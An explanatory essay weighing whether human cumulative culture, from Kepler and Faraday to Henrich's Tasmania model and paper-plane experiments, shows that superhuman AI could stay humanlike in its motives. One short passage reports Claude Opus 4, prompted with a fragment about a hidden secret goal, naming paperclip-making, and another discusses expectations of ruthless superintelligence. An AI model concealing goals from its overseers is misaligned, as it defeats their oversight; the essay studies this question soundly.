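# Students who surpass their teachers: does human cumulative culture show that superhuman AI could stay humanlike?

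## What is being compared, and what would the comparison have to show?

People often end up knowing more than their teachers. Johannes Kepler used the planetary observations that the astronomer Tycho Brahe had collected in the late 1500s to discover that the planets move in ellipses, which Brahe never realized. Some AI systems have done something that looks similar. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that had learned the board game Go from a huge library of human games and then from playing against itself, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. People who argue about the future of AI sometimes compare such cases and draw a further lesson. Kepler surpassed Brahe and still had human ambitions and worries, so perhaps an AI that learns from people and then surpasses them could stay humanlike too.

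A machine might be like people in its methods, its concepts, its way of talking or its motives. Motives are what an agent wants for its own sake, as distinct from what it knows or can do, and they are the main reason the comparison matters. A superhuman system (one that does some stated task better than the best people) is less alarming if it wants roughly what decent people want, though it is still not harmless, since people want all sorts of things.

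### How developers make a language model

The AI systems in this comparison are mostly large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that predicts what comes next in a text. Developers train it in stages.

In pretraining, the network learns to predict each next word in an enormous body of mostly human text. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a medical example in *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A patient has become confused and shaky, and the doctor's report continues, "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". The model assigns a 70 percent probability to "elevated" and 20 percent to "normal". The actual next word is "normal", so gradient descent adjusts every parameter very slightly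 to make that word a little more likely. After enough of this the model has learned a good deal of medicine, because guessing the word well means guessing what happened to the patient. In one way its task is harder than the doctor's, because it has to predict a result that the doctor only had to write down.

Much text is by or about people, so the model learns to predict people as well. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires some model of Obama, and continuing a story requires some understanding of what its characters want. They call the characters a model can play "personas". On their account, the later stages of training mostly select and refine one persona, the helpful Assistant that users talk to.

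Those later stages are called post-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a higher score. Nobody can write an exact formula for helpfulness, but people can usually say which of two attempts they prefer, and developers turn many such preferences into a score. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* illustrates this with a pair of backflips. In mathematics and programming, developers often don't need human preferences, because a computer can check whether the answer is right or whether the software passes its tests. These automatic scores are called verifiable rewards, and training on them became a major stage in 2025. Models trained this way learn to break a problem into parts and to abandon an approach that is failing. Developers then freeze the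 parameters and release the model. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the news outlet Transformer contrasts this with animals, which learn partly by doing things in the real world.

Pretraining rewards a model for matching what a person wrote. In reinforcement learning, a program that passes a software test gets the same score whether any competent engineer would have written it or none would have thought of it. So the stage most able to take a model beyond human ability also has the least human influence. Researchers and their readers disagree about how much of a model's ability comes from each stage. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), credits pretraining with nearly all of it. One of his readers objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing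 share of the work.

### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the argument from human learners goes like this:

1. People come to exceed those they learned from, singly and as whole societies.
2. They keep recognisably human motives while doing so.
3. Language models start from human knowledge and humanlike dispositions, and they exceed their sources by similar means.
4. So superhuman models could stay humanlike in their motives.

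The comparison involves two claims. The **ability claim** is that a learner can exceed its source in ability. The **motive claim** is that it can do so while keeping the source's motives. The two are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. IBM's Deep Blue played far better chess than any of its programmers, which settles the ability claim for chess but provides no evidence about motives.

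The premise that models start out with humanlike dispositions has decent support, up to a point. Anthropic, which develops Claude, writes in *Persona selection model* that humanlike behaviour "appears to be the default" and that it would not know how to train an assistant without it. Marks and colleagues, who work there, give some odd examples. Claude, explaining why humans crave sugar, talks about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie, which it is very unlikely to have been trained to say.

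But these resemblances are in manner and self-description. They don't establish that the model has anything like human motives, and Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the persona explains. Human text also contains many characters we wouldn't want a model to resemble. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a fragment about not revealing its secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock goal of rogue AIs in stories about AI takeover.

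### Who accepts the ability claim

Yudkowsky and Soares are about as pessimistic as anyone in this debate, but they defend the ability claim. "Students can exceed their masters," they write in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* A student can watch a teacher, learn what the teacher is doing, and then do it faster, make fewer mistakes, or put the teacher's techniques to some new use.

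Yudkowsky and Soares also apply the Brahe example to AI. Suppose an AI has read only texts from 1601 and earlier, and has to predict each position of Mars that Brahe will enter in his journal. Brahe does not know the laws of planetary motion, but Mars follows them, so any part of the network that gets closer to the laws will predict the journal better, and gradient descent will strengthen that part. This argument is about what is possible in principle, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention studies in which LLMs trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. When they drafted the answer in early 2025, they judged that LLMs were not quite able to exceed their teachers. They have since added a note that AIs now do novel mathematical work and outperform human mathematicians in some ways.

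One can get to the same place without any view about catastrophe. Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, observes that people's answers to a question vary a lot, both from one person to the next and within the same person, so a model that gives a steady answer has an edge over them. A model can also answer like an ichthyologist about fish and like a Ukrainian about Ukraine, which no single person is likely to manage. (Researchers use the word transcendence for the case where a model that only imitates a group of experts outperforms every one of them.)

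The disagreement is about how far learners can go beyond what they were taught, and how they get there. *A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* notes that pretraining teaches a model to predict people with IQs of roughly 50 to 150, and that a mind with an IQ of 1000 never appears in the data. Byrnes thinks imitation alone will never take a model far beyond what humans have written, but he has no doubt that learners can go far beyond what they inherit, because humanity did. Humans invented language, science and a $100 trillion economy with the same brain design they had in Pleistocene Africa and without training data from any outside source.

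Neither Byrnes nor Yudkowsky and Soares find this reassuring. Byrnes thinks humanity managed it through consequentialist search, which means looking for the actions that best bring about a desired outcome, and he expects a machine that searches this way to be ruthless unless someone works out how to prevent it. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an excellent actress who studies all the drunks in a bar until she can predict each of them individually, without becoming drunk herself. They argue that a network that learns to predict many different humans likewise does not become one by doing so. They grant, in *If AIs are trained on human data*, that such training makes human concepts more salient to an AI, but they think this "doesn't help much".

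### Who asserts the motive claim

It is harder to find someone who cites human learners as evidence that an AI's humanlike motives would last. In Byrnes's post, the human comparison comes from "Optimist", a character he made up to argue with. Optimist says that humans and LLMs are the only minds anyone has ever seen, and that almost none of them are ruthless sociopaths. Byrnes writes the part fairly, but he opposes the position, so his version of it may not be the strongest.

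Some people do argue that superhuman AI could stay humanlike. The clearest statement is Fiora's comment on J Bostock's *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* (2026), which holds that developers can shape a model's values early, in a way that would "remain continuous as the model scaled to superintelligence". In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso is fairly but not fully convinced that AIs will end up doing what their developers intend. His evidence is that models get smarter and better at following intent as developers apply more reinforcement learning. This is close to the motive claim but not the same, since an obedient system need not want what people want. *Alignment By Default?*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, argues that models absorb norms and values as they learn to predict human text. It expects only "partial alignment", says that models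 inherit all of us and not just the best of us, and leaves open whether the situation will last. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a forum post, makes the broadest claim, that any superintelligence descended from language models will carry the deep structure of human values.

Fiora, Garriga-Alonso and the Cosmos essayist argue from training data and the behaviour of models, not from students or the history of culture. As an argument about motives, the comparison with human learners is therefore mostly implied, or reported by people who reject it. One of Byrnes's commenters comes closest to defending it directly, suggesting that a model might keep learning in the light of the values it already has, somewhat as people keep learning under the influence of their social instincts. Bostock, answering Fiora, thinks LLM training is too unlike human learning for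 such a parallel to hold.

### "Could" and "will by default"

How much the human case has to show depends on the conclusion we want to draw from it. If the conclusion is only that superhuman AI could stay humanlike, one precedent is enough. Kepler is a useful counterexample to the claim that nothing can surpass its teachers without losing their motives, but refuting that claim establishes little.

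"Will by default" is a far stronger conclusion. Byrnes uses "by default" to mean in the absence of techniques that nobody has invented yet, which is a sensible reading. On that reading, the claim that superhuman models will stay humanlike by default means that the ordinary way of making them produces this result. A precedent from another domain can establish this only if whatever produced the result there is also present when these models are made. People use the phrase with very different levels of confidence. *Alignment By Default*, an older post, argued that there was a plausible path to an aligned AI without special effort, and put the chance at about 10 percent. Garriga-Alonso uses nearly the same words for something he expects to happen.

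So we need a test, and a simple one will do: **an analogy carries a conclusion only as far as the cause of that conclusion is present on both sides.**

The comparison supports the ability claim. Kepler surpassed Brahe because the observations contained a regularity that Brahe had not extracted. Human text also contains regularities that people have not extracted, and gradient descent favours whatever parts of a network find them. The same cause is present in both cases, so the conclusion carries over, at least to the extent that regularities remain and the network can find them.

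Kepler still had human motives after he surpassed Brahe, but surely not because of anything in Brahe's tables. He would have had pride and affections even as a baker's apprentice. Byrnes attributes such motives to social instincts that evolution gave people. If he is right, Kepler's motives stayed human because of something that learning barely changes. An LLM has nothing obviously like that. Its humanlike dispositions depend on the same parameters that later training adjusts. Later training won't necessarily remove them, but the human precedent isn't evidence that they will last, so a case that they will has to rest on facts about models.

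The actress analogy also has trouble with the test. She stays sober partly because she had an identity of her own before she walked into the bar. A network has none before training, and the two sides disagree about whether there is anything behind the characters it plays. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more convincingly that actually being drunk would make her predictions worse, so a process that selects for good predictions would select against it. That argument does apply to machines. It works well for drunkenness but much less well for kindness, because kindness need not make predictions worse.

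The comparison hardly applies to some machines. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned Go entirely by playing against itself and, as Yudkowsky and Soares recount, passed the top human players after three days. It had no human teacher whose motives it could keep or lose. The more a future system gains its abilities without human teachers, the less relevant Kepler's example is to it.

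Human history is also a limited precedent because no person has become superintelligent. Bostock argued that an LLM on its way to superintelligence will have no example of a kind, human-ish superintelligence to copy. A commenter replied that people trying to make themselves superintelligent wouldn't have one either, which seems right. Everyone who has surpassed a teacher did it with the same sort of brain as the teacher's, so nobody has yet seen what happens to a person's motives when their brain becomes superhuman.

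## How does one person come to exceed everyone who taught them?

Kepler surpassed Brahe by finding a pattern in data that Brahe already had. A student can also combine what different teachers knew separately, stop making a teacher's mistakes, practise for years, take a method into a field where nobody has used it, or discover something by experiment that no teacher knew. Students who far surpass their teachers usually do several of these at once, so it is hard to measure how much each contributes.

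### Combining what several teachers knew

Most biologists train under one mentor for their doctorate and another for their postdoc, the temporary research job that follows. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) compared the wording of abstracts by 18,856 life science researchers with that of abstracts by both their mentors, leaving out papers that researchers and mentors had written together. They counted researchers as successful if they went on to train at least one other person, which 60 percent never did. Successful researchers tended to have had two mentors whose work was dissimilar and to have done work that resembled both.

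That fits the idea that they had combined knowledge that neither mentor had in full. But Liénard and colleagues say that part of the explanation could be that dissimilar mentors know different people, including some who are hiring. The mentors' dissimilarity was also a much weaker predictor of success than the year someone finished training or the number of people the mentors had trained.

Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, studied combinations in papers instead of careers. They took every pair of journals cited together in each of 17.9 million papers and compared how often the pair occurred with how often it would have occurred if the citations were shuffled at random. In 1980, for example, citing the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* with *Experientia* was ordinary, but citing it with *Life Sciences* was rarer than chance. They measured a paper's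 overall conventionality by its median pair. They counted it as also having unusual combinations if the pair a tenth of the way up from its most unusual one was rarer than chance. They called a paper a hit if it was in the top 5 percent for citations eight years after publication.

| Hits per 100 papers | With an unusual streak | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional overall | 9.11 | 5.82 |
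| Less conventional overall | 5.33 | 2.05 |

The most successful papers were very conventional on the whole, with a few odd pairings mixed in. Success here means citations, though, which measure what other scientists noticed, and a mostly familiar paper may do well partly because more people can follow it. (Newton presented his laws of gravitation in old-fashioned geometry, although he had used his new calculus to work them out.) People also often combine ideas in groups. About half of the papers with three or more authors included odd pairings, compared with 36 percent of single-author papers.

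Still, one person can do it by reading. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist with no medical training, noticed from published papers that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go white and numb in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood. A separate set of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Hardly anyone had cited both sets, and Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. He got the idea from reading alone, but it took a clinical trial to find out whether it was right.

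### Dropping a teacher's mistakes

A deaf boy whom researchers call Simon learned American Sign Language from his deaf parents, who were not fluent. He had no better signers to copy. Singleton and Newport studied his signing when he was seven (*When learners surpass their models*, 2004). Simon consistently followed grammatical rules that his parents followed only some of the time.

Not every learner does this. Hudson Kam and Newport taught adults an artificial language in which one grammatical marker appeared unpredictably. The adults learned the language but used the marker about as inconsistently as they had heard it. Children were more likely to pick one form and use it consistently. Simon's improvement therefore depended on something he brought to the task as well as on what he learned from his parents.

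This only works for mistakes that teachers make some of the time. If Simon's parents had always made the same mistake, he would presumably have learned it perfectly. Having many teachers helps because one may be right where another is wrong, and a model that imitates many people can benefit in the same way. But having many teachers doesn't help with a mistake they all share.

### Long practice with feedback

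The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson spent much of his career arguing that expert skill comes mainly from what he called deliberate practice. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, give four criteria for it. A qualified teacher trains the student individually, the student can hold the goal in mind, the exercise gives immediate feedback, and the student can try again repeatedly. A violinist imagines how a passage should sound, plays it, hears the difference and adjusts. The teacher is there for perhaps an hour a week, but the violinist can judge every attempt by ear, so the student needn't stop at what the teacher can play.

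In 1993 Ericsson and two colleagues asked 30 violin students in Berlin how much they had practised alone over their lives. The better the group, the more hours it reported, and Ericsson concluded that practice could largely account for differences in skill. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell turned this into the "10,000-hour rule", which Ericsson disliked. He thought winning an international piano competition took closer to 25,000 hours.

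In *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (2019), Macnamara and Maitra repeated the study with 39 violinists in Cleveland. This time the interviewers did not know which group a player belonged to, and the players did not know there were groups.

| Average hours of practice alone by age 18 | Berlin, 1993 | Cleveland, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 |
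| Less accomplished violinists | 3,420 | 4,558 |

The less accomplished players had again practised least, but the best had practised no more than the good players. Group differences accounted for 26 percent of the variation in practice hours, compared with 48 percent in Berlin. Both studies used small samples and relied on players' memories of their practice. When the players kept diaries for a week, they recorded less practice than they had estimated.

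*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara and colleagues, 2014) pooled 88 studies covering 11,135 people, and a *Corrigendum* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2018) later corrected its figures. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) reports the corrected results. Practice explained 24 percent of the differences in performance in games, 23 percent in music, 20 percent in sports, 5 percent in education, 1 percent in professions and 14 percent overall.

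Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, objected that the analysis counted activities such as attending lectures. Ericsson and Harwell excluded most of the 88 studies and got 29 percent from the rest, or 61 percent after correcting for measurement error. Hambrick and colleagues replied that the 61 percent assumes people's estimates of their practice are rather unreliable. With the higher reliability that Ericsson himself had reported earlier, it falls to about 46 percent. They also pointed out that he was now rejecting studies he had once cited in his favour, including some of his own. Their complaint about shifting definitions seems fair, but even by their figures, practice is important in music, games and sports.

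These percentages describe differences between people. They don't measure how far practice can take one person, and the two sides hardly disagree about that. In an early experiment by Ericsson, a college student with an ordinary memory, who could repeat about 7 random digits, practised for more than 200 hours and reached 79. Nobody taught him a method, but he was a keen runner and worked out that he could remember groups of digits as race times.

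In the studies that Ericsson and Harwell kept, practice with a teacher's guidance predicted performance only slightly better than practice without it (correlations of 0.56 and 0.51), a difference that could easily be chance. In the Cleveland study, hours of teacher-designed practice explained no more of the variation in performance than total hours alone. Feedback seems able to take over from teachers. If students could improve only with a teacher who knew what to do next, it would be hard to see how any of them surpassed the best teachers.

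But the feedback has to be informative. Before the correction, Macnamara and colleagues found that practice explained 24 percent of the differences in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12 percent in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4 percent in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. One plausible reason is that people can't learn much from any single result when the same action brings different results each time.

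### Taking a method into a new field

The best evidence on what students gain from a good teacher comes from Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*. They followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published nearly 1.2 million papers between 1960 and 2017. To account for talented students seeking out famous mentors, they grouped mentors who were similar on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank, but one of whom would later win a scientific prize. They then looked at students who had graduated before the prize.

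The future prizewinners' students were 5.2 times as likely as the others to win prizes themselves. After Ma and colleagues adjusted for differences such as the students' own citations and coauthors, the figure was 2.1. This is still a large effect, though the matching can't rule out that some students recognised a mentor who was likely to succeed. The future prizewinners' students had fewer citations than the others for about ten years after graduation, and more after that.

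The most successful protégés worked on topics unlike their mentor's and wrote few of their papers with the mentor. One estimate of the coauthorship effect is about twice the other, but in both, protégés who wrote a smaller share of their papers with their mentor did better. Ma and colleagues suggest that the most successful protégés had picked up tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people mostly learn by working side by side. It includes how to choose a problem, frame a question and present a result, skills a scientist can use on topics the mentor never studied.

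The explanation is sensible, but the study did not measure tacit knowledge. Perhaps the most able students are simply the ones who choose their own direction. Prize committees may also give the senior author most of the credit for joint work. A student can also win a prize without surpassing a mentor who won one too.

This is in some tension with Liénard and colleagues' finding that people who resembled their mentors tended to be more successful. But the two studies measured different kinds of success, and continuing a mentor's work may well help someone get a job even if leaving it helps them win a prize.

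People who reach the very top seem more likely to have experience in more than one field. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data on 34,839 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions and leading chess players. The world's best had usually practised more widely when young, specialised less and improved more slowly at first than people just below them. *What Makes a Champion?* (Güllich, Hambrick and Macnamara) reports the same contrast between Nobel laureates and winners of national science awards.

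*Participation patterns in talent development in youth sports* points out that the best athletes had all practised their main sport a great deal, so this is not advice to avoid practice. Comparing only people who reached the top can also mislead. If early brilliance and broad experience can each help someone get there, then those at the top who lacked one will tend to have had the other, even if the two are unrelated in everyone else. Transfer of methods is also only one possible explanation. Güllich and colleagues suggest that varied experience may make people better learners, but also that people who try several fields are more likely to find one that suits them, and that specialising early has risks.

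### Faraday and Davy

Michael Faraday was a blacksmith's son who became a bookbinder's apprentice and read the books he bound. In 1812 a customer gave him tickets to lectures by Humphry Davy, the most famous chemist in Britain, who had used batteries to isolate potassium and sodium. Faraday wrote up his notes, bound them and sent them to Davy, who hired him as a laboratory assistant the next year.

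Davy gave Faraday a thorough training in chemical analysis and the use of batteries, and the idea that electricity and chemical attraction were closely connected. He also took Faraday on a long tour of Europe, where Faraday met other scientists, including André-Marie Ampère and Alessandro Volta, the inventor of the battery. Faraday never learned much mathematics.

In 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted found that an electric current turns a compass needle. Faraday agreed to write a survey of electromagnetism for a journal, and he repeated the main experiments for it. William Wollaston, a friend of Davy's, had been trying without success to make a wire spin on its own axis near a magnet. In September 1821 Faraday hung a wire with its end in a bowl of mercury and made it circle a magnet for as long as the current flowed, which was the ancestor of the electric motor. Some people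 accused him of stealing the idea from Wollaston. Volta's battery, Ørsted's effect and Wollaston's hope of rotation already existed, but nobody else had combined them in a way that worked.

Faraday's greatest discovery was different. Since a current could produce magnetism, it seemed natural that magnetism should produce a current. Several people looked for this effect, and Faraday himself tried and failed in the 1820s. In August 1831 he wound two separate coils of wire on an iron ring, connected one to a battery and ran the other past a magnetic needle. The needle jumped when he connected the battery and jumped the other way when he disconnected it. It did nothing while the current flowed steadily, because magnetism produces a current only while it is changing.

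Davy could not have taught him this, and what people already knew was misleading. A steady current produces steady magnetism, which suggested that steady magnetism would produce a steady current. The Swiss physicist Jean-Daniel Colladon nearly found the effect in 1825. As the story goes, he put his needle in another room to keep his magnet from disturbing it, and by the time he walked over to look, it had settled again.

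Faraday also used experiments to correct one of Davy's mistakes. Davy thought that when a battery breaks up a compound, the metal poles pull its parts away by attraction. This was a common view, so consulting more teachers would not have helped much. In 1833 Faraday passed electricity through the air to break up a salt solution that no metal pole touched, and concluded that the poles did not pull the parts away.

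### Inherited material and new feedback

Someone locked in a good library could still surpass the people who wrote the books. They could combine two subjects, as Swanson did, or find a pattern in old tables, as Kepler did. They could also compare the books and drop mistakes that only some of the authors made. But they could not learn from a library in 1830 that the needle jumps only when the current changes.

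Practice requires feedback, but people can get it without a laboratory. A violinist needs to hear the sound. A chess player can learn a lot alone with a board, because the rules determine who has won, and a mathematician can check a proof on paper. In these subjects people can go well beyond their teachers without learning any new facts about the physical world. AlphaGo Zero got this kind of feedback by playing against itself.

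Taking a method into a new field falls in between. The method comes from a teacher, and the knowledge of the new field may too, but a person usually has to try them together to find out whether they work. The same is true of many combinations. Swanson's reader in the library could come up with a hundred ideas like fish oil, but couldn't reliably tell which to build on without a trial.

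## How does knowledge grow beyond any one mind?

Faraday did not have to invent the battery he used, and later engineers did not have to repeat his experiments before they built generators. They benefited from cumulative culture, in which people learn knowledge and techniques from others, improve them and pass them on. Over generations, this produces things that nobody could have invented alone.

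Hunter-gatherers also rely on knowledge built up over generations. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) quotes an example from the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. To live in the Kalahari desert, the !Kung have to know which plants they can eat and where to find them in each season, how to find water, and how to make poison for their arrows. The Inuit need different knowledge to live on Arctic ice. Both peoples have the same kind of brain, so the difference in their skills must come mostly from what they have learned.

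### The ratchet

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared the process to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that can turn in only one direction. Someone makes a crude version of a tool, and a later user improves it. Others adopt the improvement, perhaps keeping it unchanged for generations, until somebody improves it again. Social learning, meaning learning from other individuals or from what they made, prevents slipping back by preserving the improvement after the person who thought of it dies.

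Researchers have used the term cumulative culture in many different ways. Mesoudi and Thornton reduce it to four core criteria:

1. Someone changes a behaviour or a product, whether by insight, trial and error or accident.
2. Others learn the change from them.
3. The change improves performance.
4. This happens repeatedly, so that performance keeps improving.

A clever trick that no one else learns from its inventor fails the second criterion. First names spread by copying and change over time, but they don't get better, so they fail the third. Meerkat pups learned from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a new food that experimenters had introduced, but the meerkats never improved on the habit, so the habit fails the fourth.

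Mesoudi and Thornton use "performance" to mean whatever the individuals want or value, such as a sharper blade, a shorter route or a more attractive dress. Motives are therefore part of the ratchet, because they determine which changes count as improvements and so which ones people keep.

### Henrich's model

Copies are usually worse than the original, but a craft doesn't have to decay even if most apprentices end up less skilled than their master. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, worked out the conditions under which it does.

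In his model, each of the N learners in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. The most common result falls short of that person's skill by α, the copying loss. But results vary, with a spread β, and occasionally a learner surpasses that person through luck or a fruitful mistake. The next generation then copies that learner.

Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Far out in that tail, the chance of beating the most common result by more than x shrinks in proportion to e^(−x/β). So the best of N learners will typically beat it by roughly β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The exact average is β(0.577 + ln N). Each generation therefore loses α in copying, and its best learner makes up β(0.577 + ln N). The average learner trails the best by a constant margin,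 so average skill changes by the same amount:

change in skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill rises if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577) and falls if it is smaller.

Suppose α is 7 and β is 1. Any one learner has about one chance in 1,100 of surpassing the person they copy, but about 616 learners are enough to keep skill in the craft from declining between generations. The table gives the change in skill per generation for this craft, an easier one and a harder one, all with β equal to 1.

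| Number of learners | Copying loss of 5 | Copying loss of 7 | Copying loss of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | +3.87 | +1.87 | +0.87 |
| 1,000 | +2.48 | +0.48 | −0.52 |
| 200 | +0.88 | −1.12 | −2.12 |

Doubling the number of learners adds only 0.69β however many there were before, so going from 500 to 1,000 helps as much as going from 5 million to 10 million. Variation also helps. If everyone makes the same mistake, nobody stands out, whereas learners who make very different mistakes are more likely to include one who does better. With perfect copying, α and β are both zero and nothing changes. (Copying a computer file preserves whatever is in it but never improves it.)

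The people in this model only need to recognise who does a task best, and don't have to understand what they are doing. Some real crafts seem to have developed in much the same way. Henrich describes how people in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows. The process took 14 steps, seven tools and four kinds of wood, and small errors could spoil the result. It is hard to believe that anyone worked all of that out from first principles.

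*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of laboratory experiments on cultural evolution, reports that a technique can improve as people pass it on even when they do not accurately understand why it works. In a 2019 experiment led by the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex, wheels improved over successive participants without any improvement in the participants' understanding of them.

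### Tasmania

Henrich built his model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools. People walked from Australia to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the 18th century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds of others, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers.

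The Tasmanians also seem to have lost things their ancestors had. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared. Fish bones vanished from the record around the same time, and the Tasmanians refused fish in disgust when Europeans later offered it to them.

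On Henrich's account, the Tasmanians were as clever as anyone else, but they were isolated by the sea and had too few people to learn from. He started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact, left out children, allowed for men and women doing different work, and got about 1,000 learners for any one craft. In the table, a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000 turns slow improvement into slow decline for the hardest craft, while the easier ones keep improving. This fits the record, since Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer over the same period. But Henrich had no measurements of α or β for any real craft, so the model shows that such a decline is possible but not that it happened.

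Henrich answers the objection that the Tasmanians may not have needed more tools in their climate by comparing them with the people of Tierra del Fuego. The Fuegians lived in a similar but harsher place and hunted similar animals, but they had bows, fishing nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes. They had also stayed in contact with larger populations to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute nearly all of this. They say that bone points are the only artefact we know the Tasmanians stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make, although in Henrich's model the hardest skills should be lost first.

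This is a serious problem for the Tasmanian case. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues from the same year, left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it. That is a fair defense of the theory, but Tasmania was the example that made it famous.

Vaesen and colleagues also object that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best craftsman around. If everybody copied only their parents, population size would make no difference. Henrich had already found that if people copy the best person a proportion p of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole rate of change is multiplied by p, so progress is slower but the break-even population stays the same. In their reply, Henrich and colleagues cite evidence that people often learn from their parents first and then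 from someone more skilled. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters.

The reply works against the extreme case, but Henrich's formula assumes that children lose nothing, on average, when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as when they copy anyone else, the break-even population rises. Nearly all new records come from learners who copy the best person, so if only a quarter of learners do, the craft needs roughly four times as many people.

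Other assumptions matter too. Vaesen's earlier paper *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) replaced the Gumbel distribution with a bell curve and found that a shrinking population still loses skill, though less readily. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) defined complexity by how much the parts of a technology depend on one another, and found that population size then mattered much less.

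Comparisons of real societies give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex toolkits, such as the risk of food shortages. Only two supported a role for population. Henrich and colleagues object that these studies used census figures, whereas the theory is about how many people share information, and a small band may be in regular contact with many others. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because few researchers have measured such contact.

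The evidence that larger populations have more complex tools is better for farmers and herders than for hunter-gatherers. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had more kinds of tools and more complex tools. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that, in several surveys of hunter-gatherers, environmental risk predicted toolkits better than population density did. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that larger societies may have better tools because they have specialists. A full-time blacksmith gets more practice than someone who also has to farm and build, although specialization means fewer people learn the craft.

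### Paper planes and spaghetti towers

Psychologists can study cumulative culture in the lab by replacing the members of a small group one by one. Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, asked people to fold a paper plane that would fly as far as possible, or to build the tallest tower they could from spaghetti and modelling clay. Ten chains of ten people did each task. A new person joined every two and a half minutes, watched the others for five minutes, built for five minutes and left. Finished planes and towers stayed on display with their measurements beside them.

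The first planes flew 2.3 metres on average and the tenth flew 7.1. Towers grew from 34 centimetres to 53, with a lot of variation between chains. Designs within a chain tended to resemble one another, as one would expect if people were building on their predecessors' work. But the planes in different chains became more alike towards the end, probably because some designs are better and people in most chains find them.

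The design meets all four core criteria, but it doesn't show knowledge growing beyond one mind, because one person can easily fold a good paper plane. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* notes that most participants had probably made paper planes before.

A later experiment with 543 students compared people working alone with chains of people (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*). Some students built eight planes in a row by themselves. The others built one plane each, in chains of eight generations, after looking at one, two or four planes from the generation before.

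| Planes from other people that each builder saw | Change in flight distance from first to eighth plane |
|---|---|
| None (one person built all eight) | +1.38 metres |
| One | +1.21 metres |
| Two | +0.22 metres |
| Four | −0.23 metres |

Eight people in a chain improved their paper planes about as much as one person making eight planes. Fay and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because the person working alone had far more practice at folding. Still, the chain only matched what one person could do in an afternoon. But the chains passed on progress to people who had never built a plane in the experiment. This matters over centuries, because no individual is around for the whole process.

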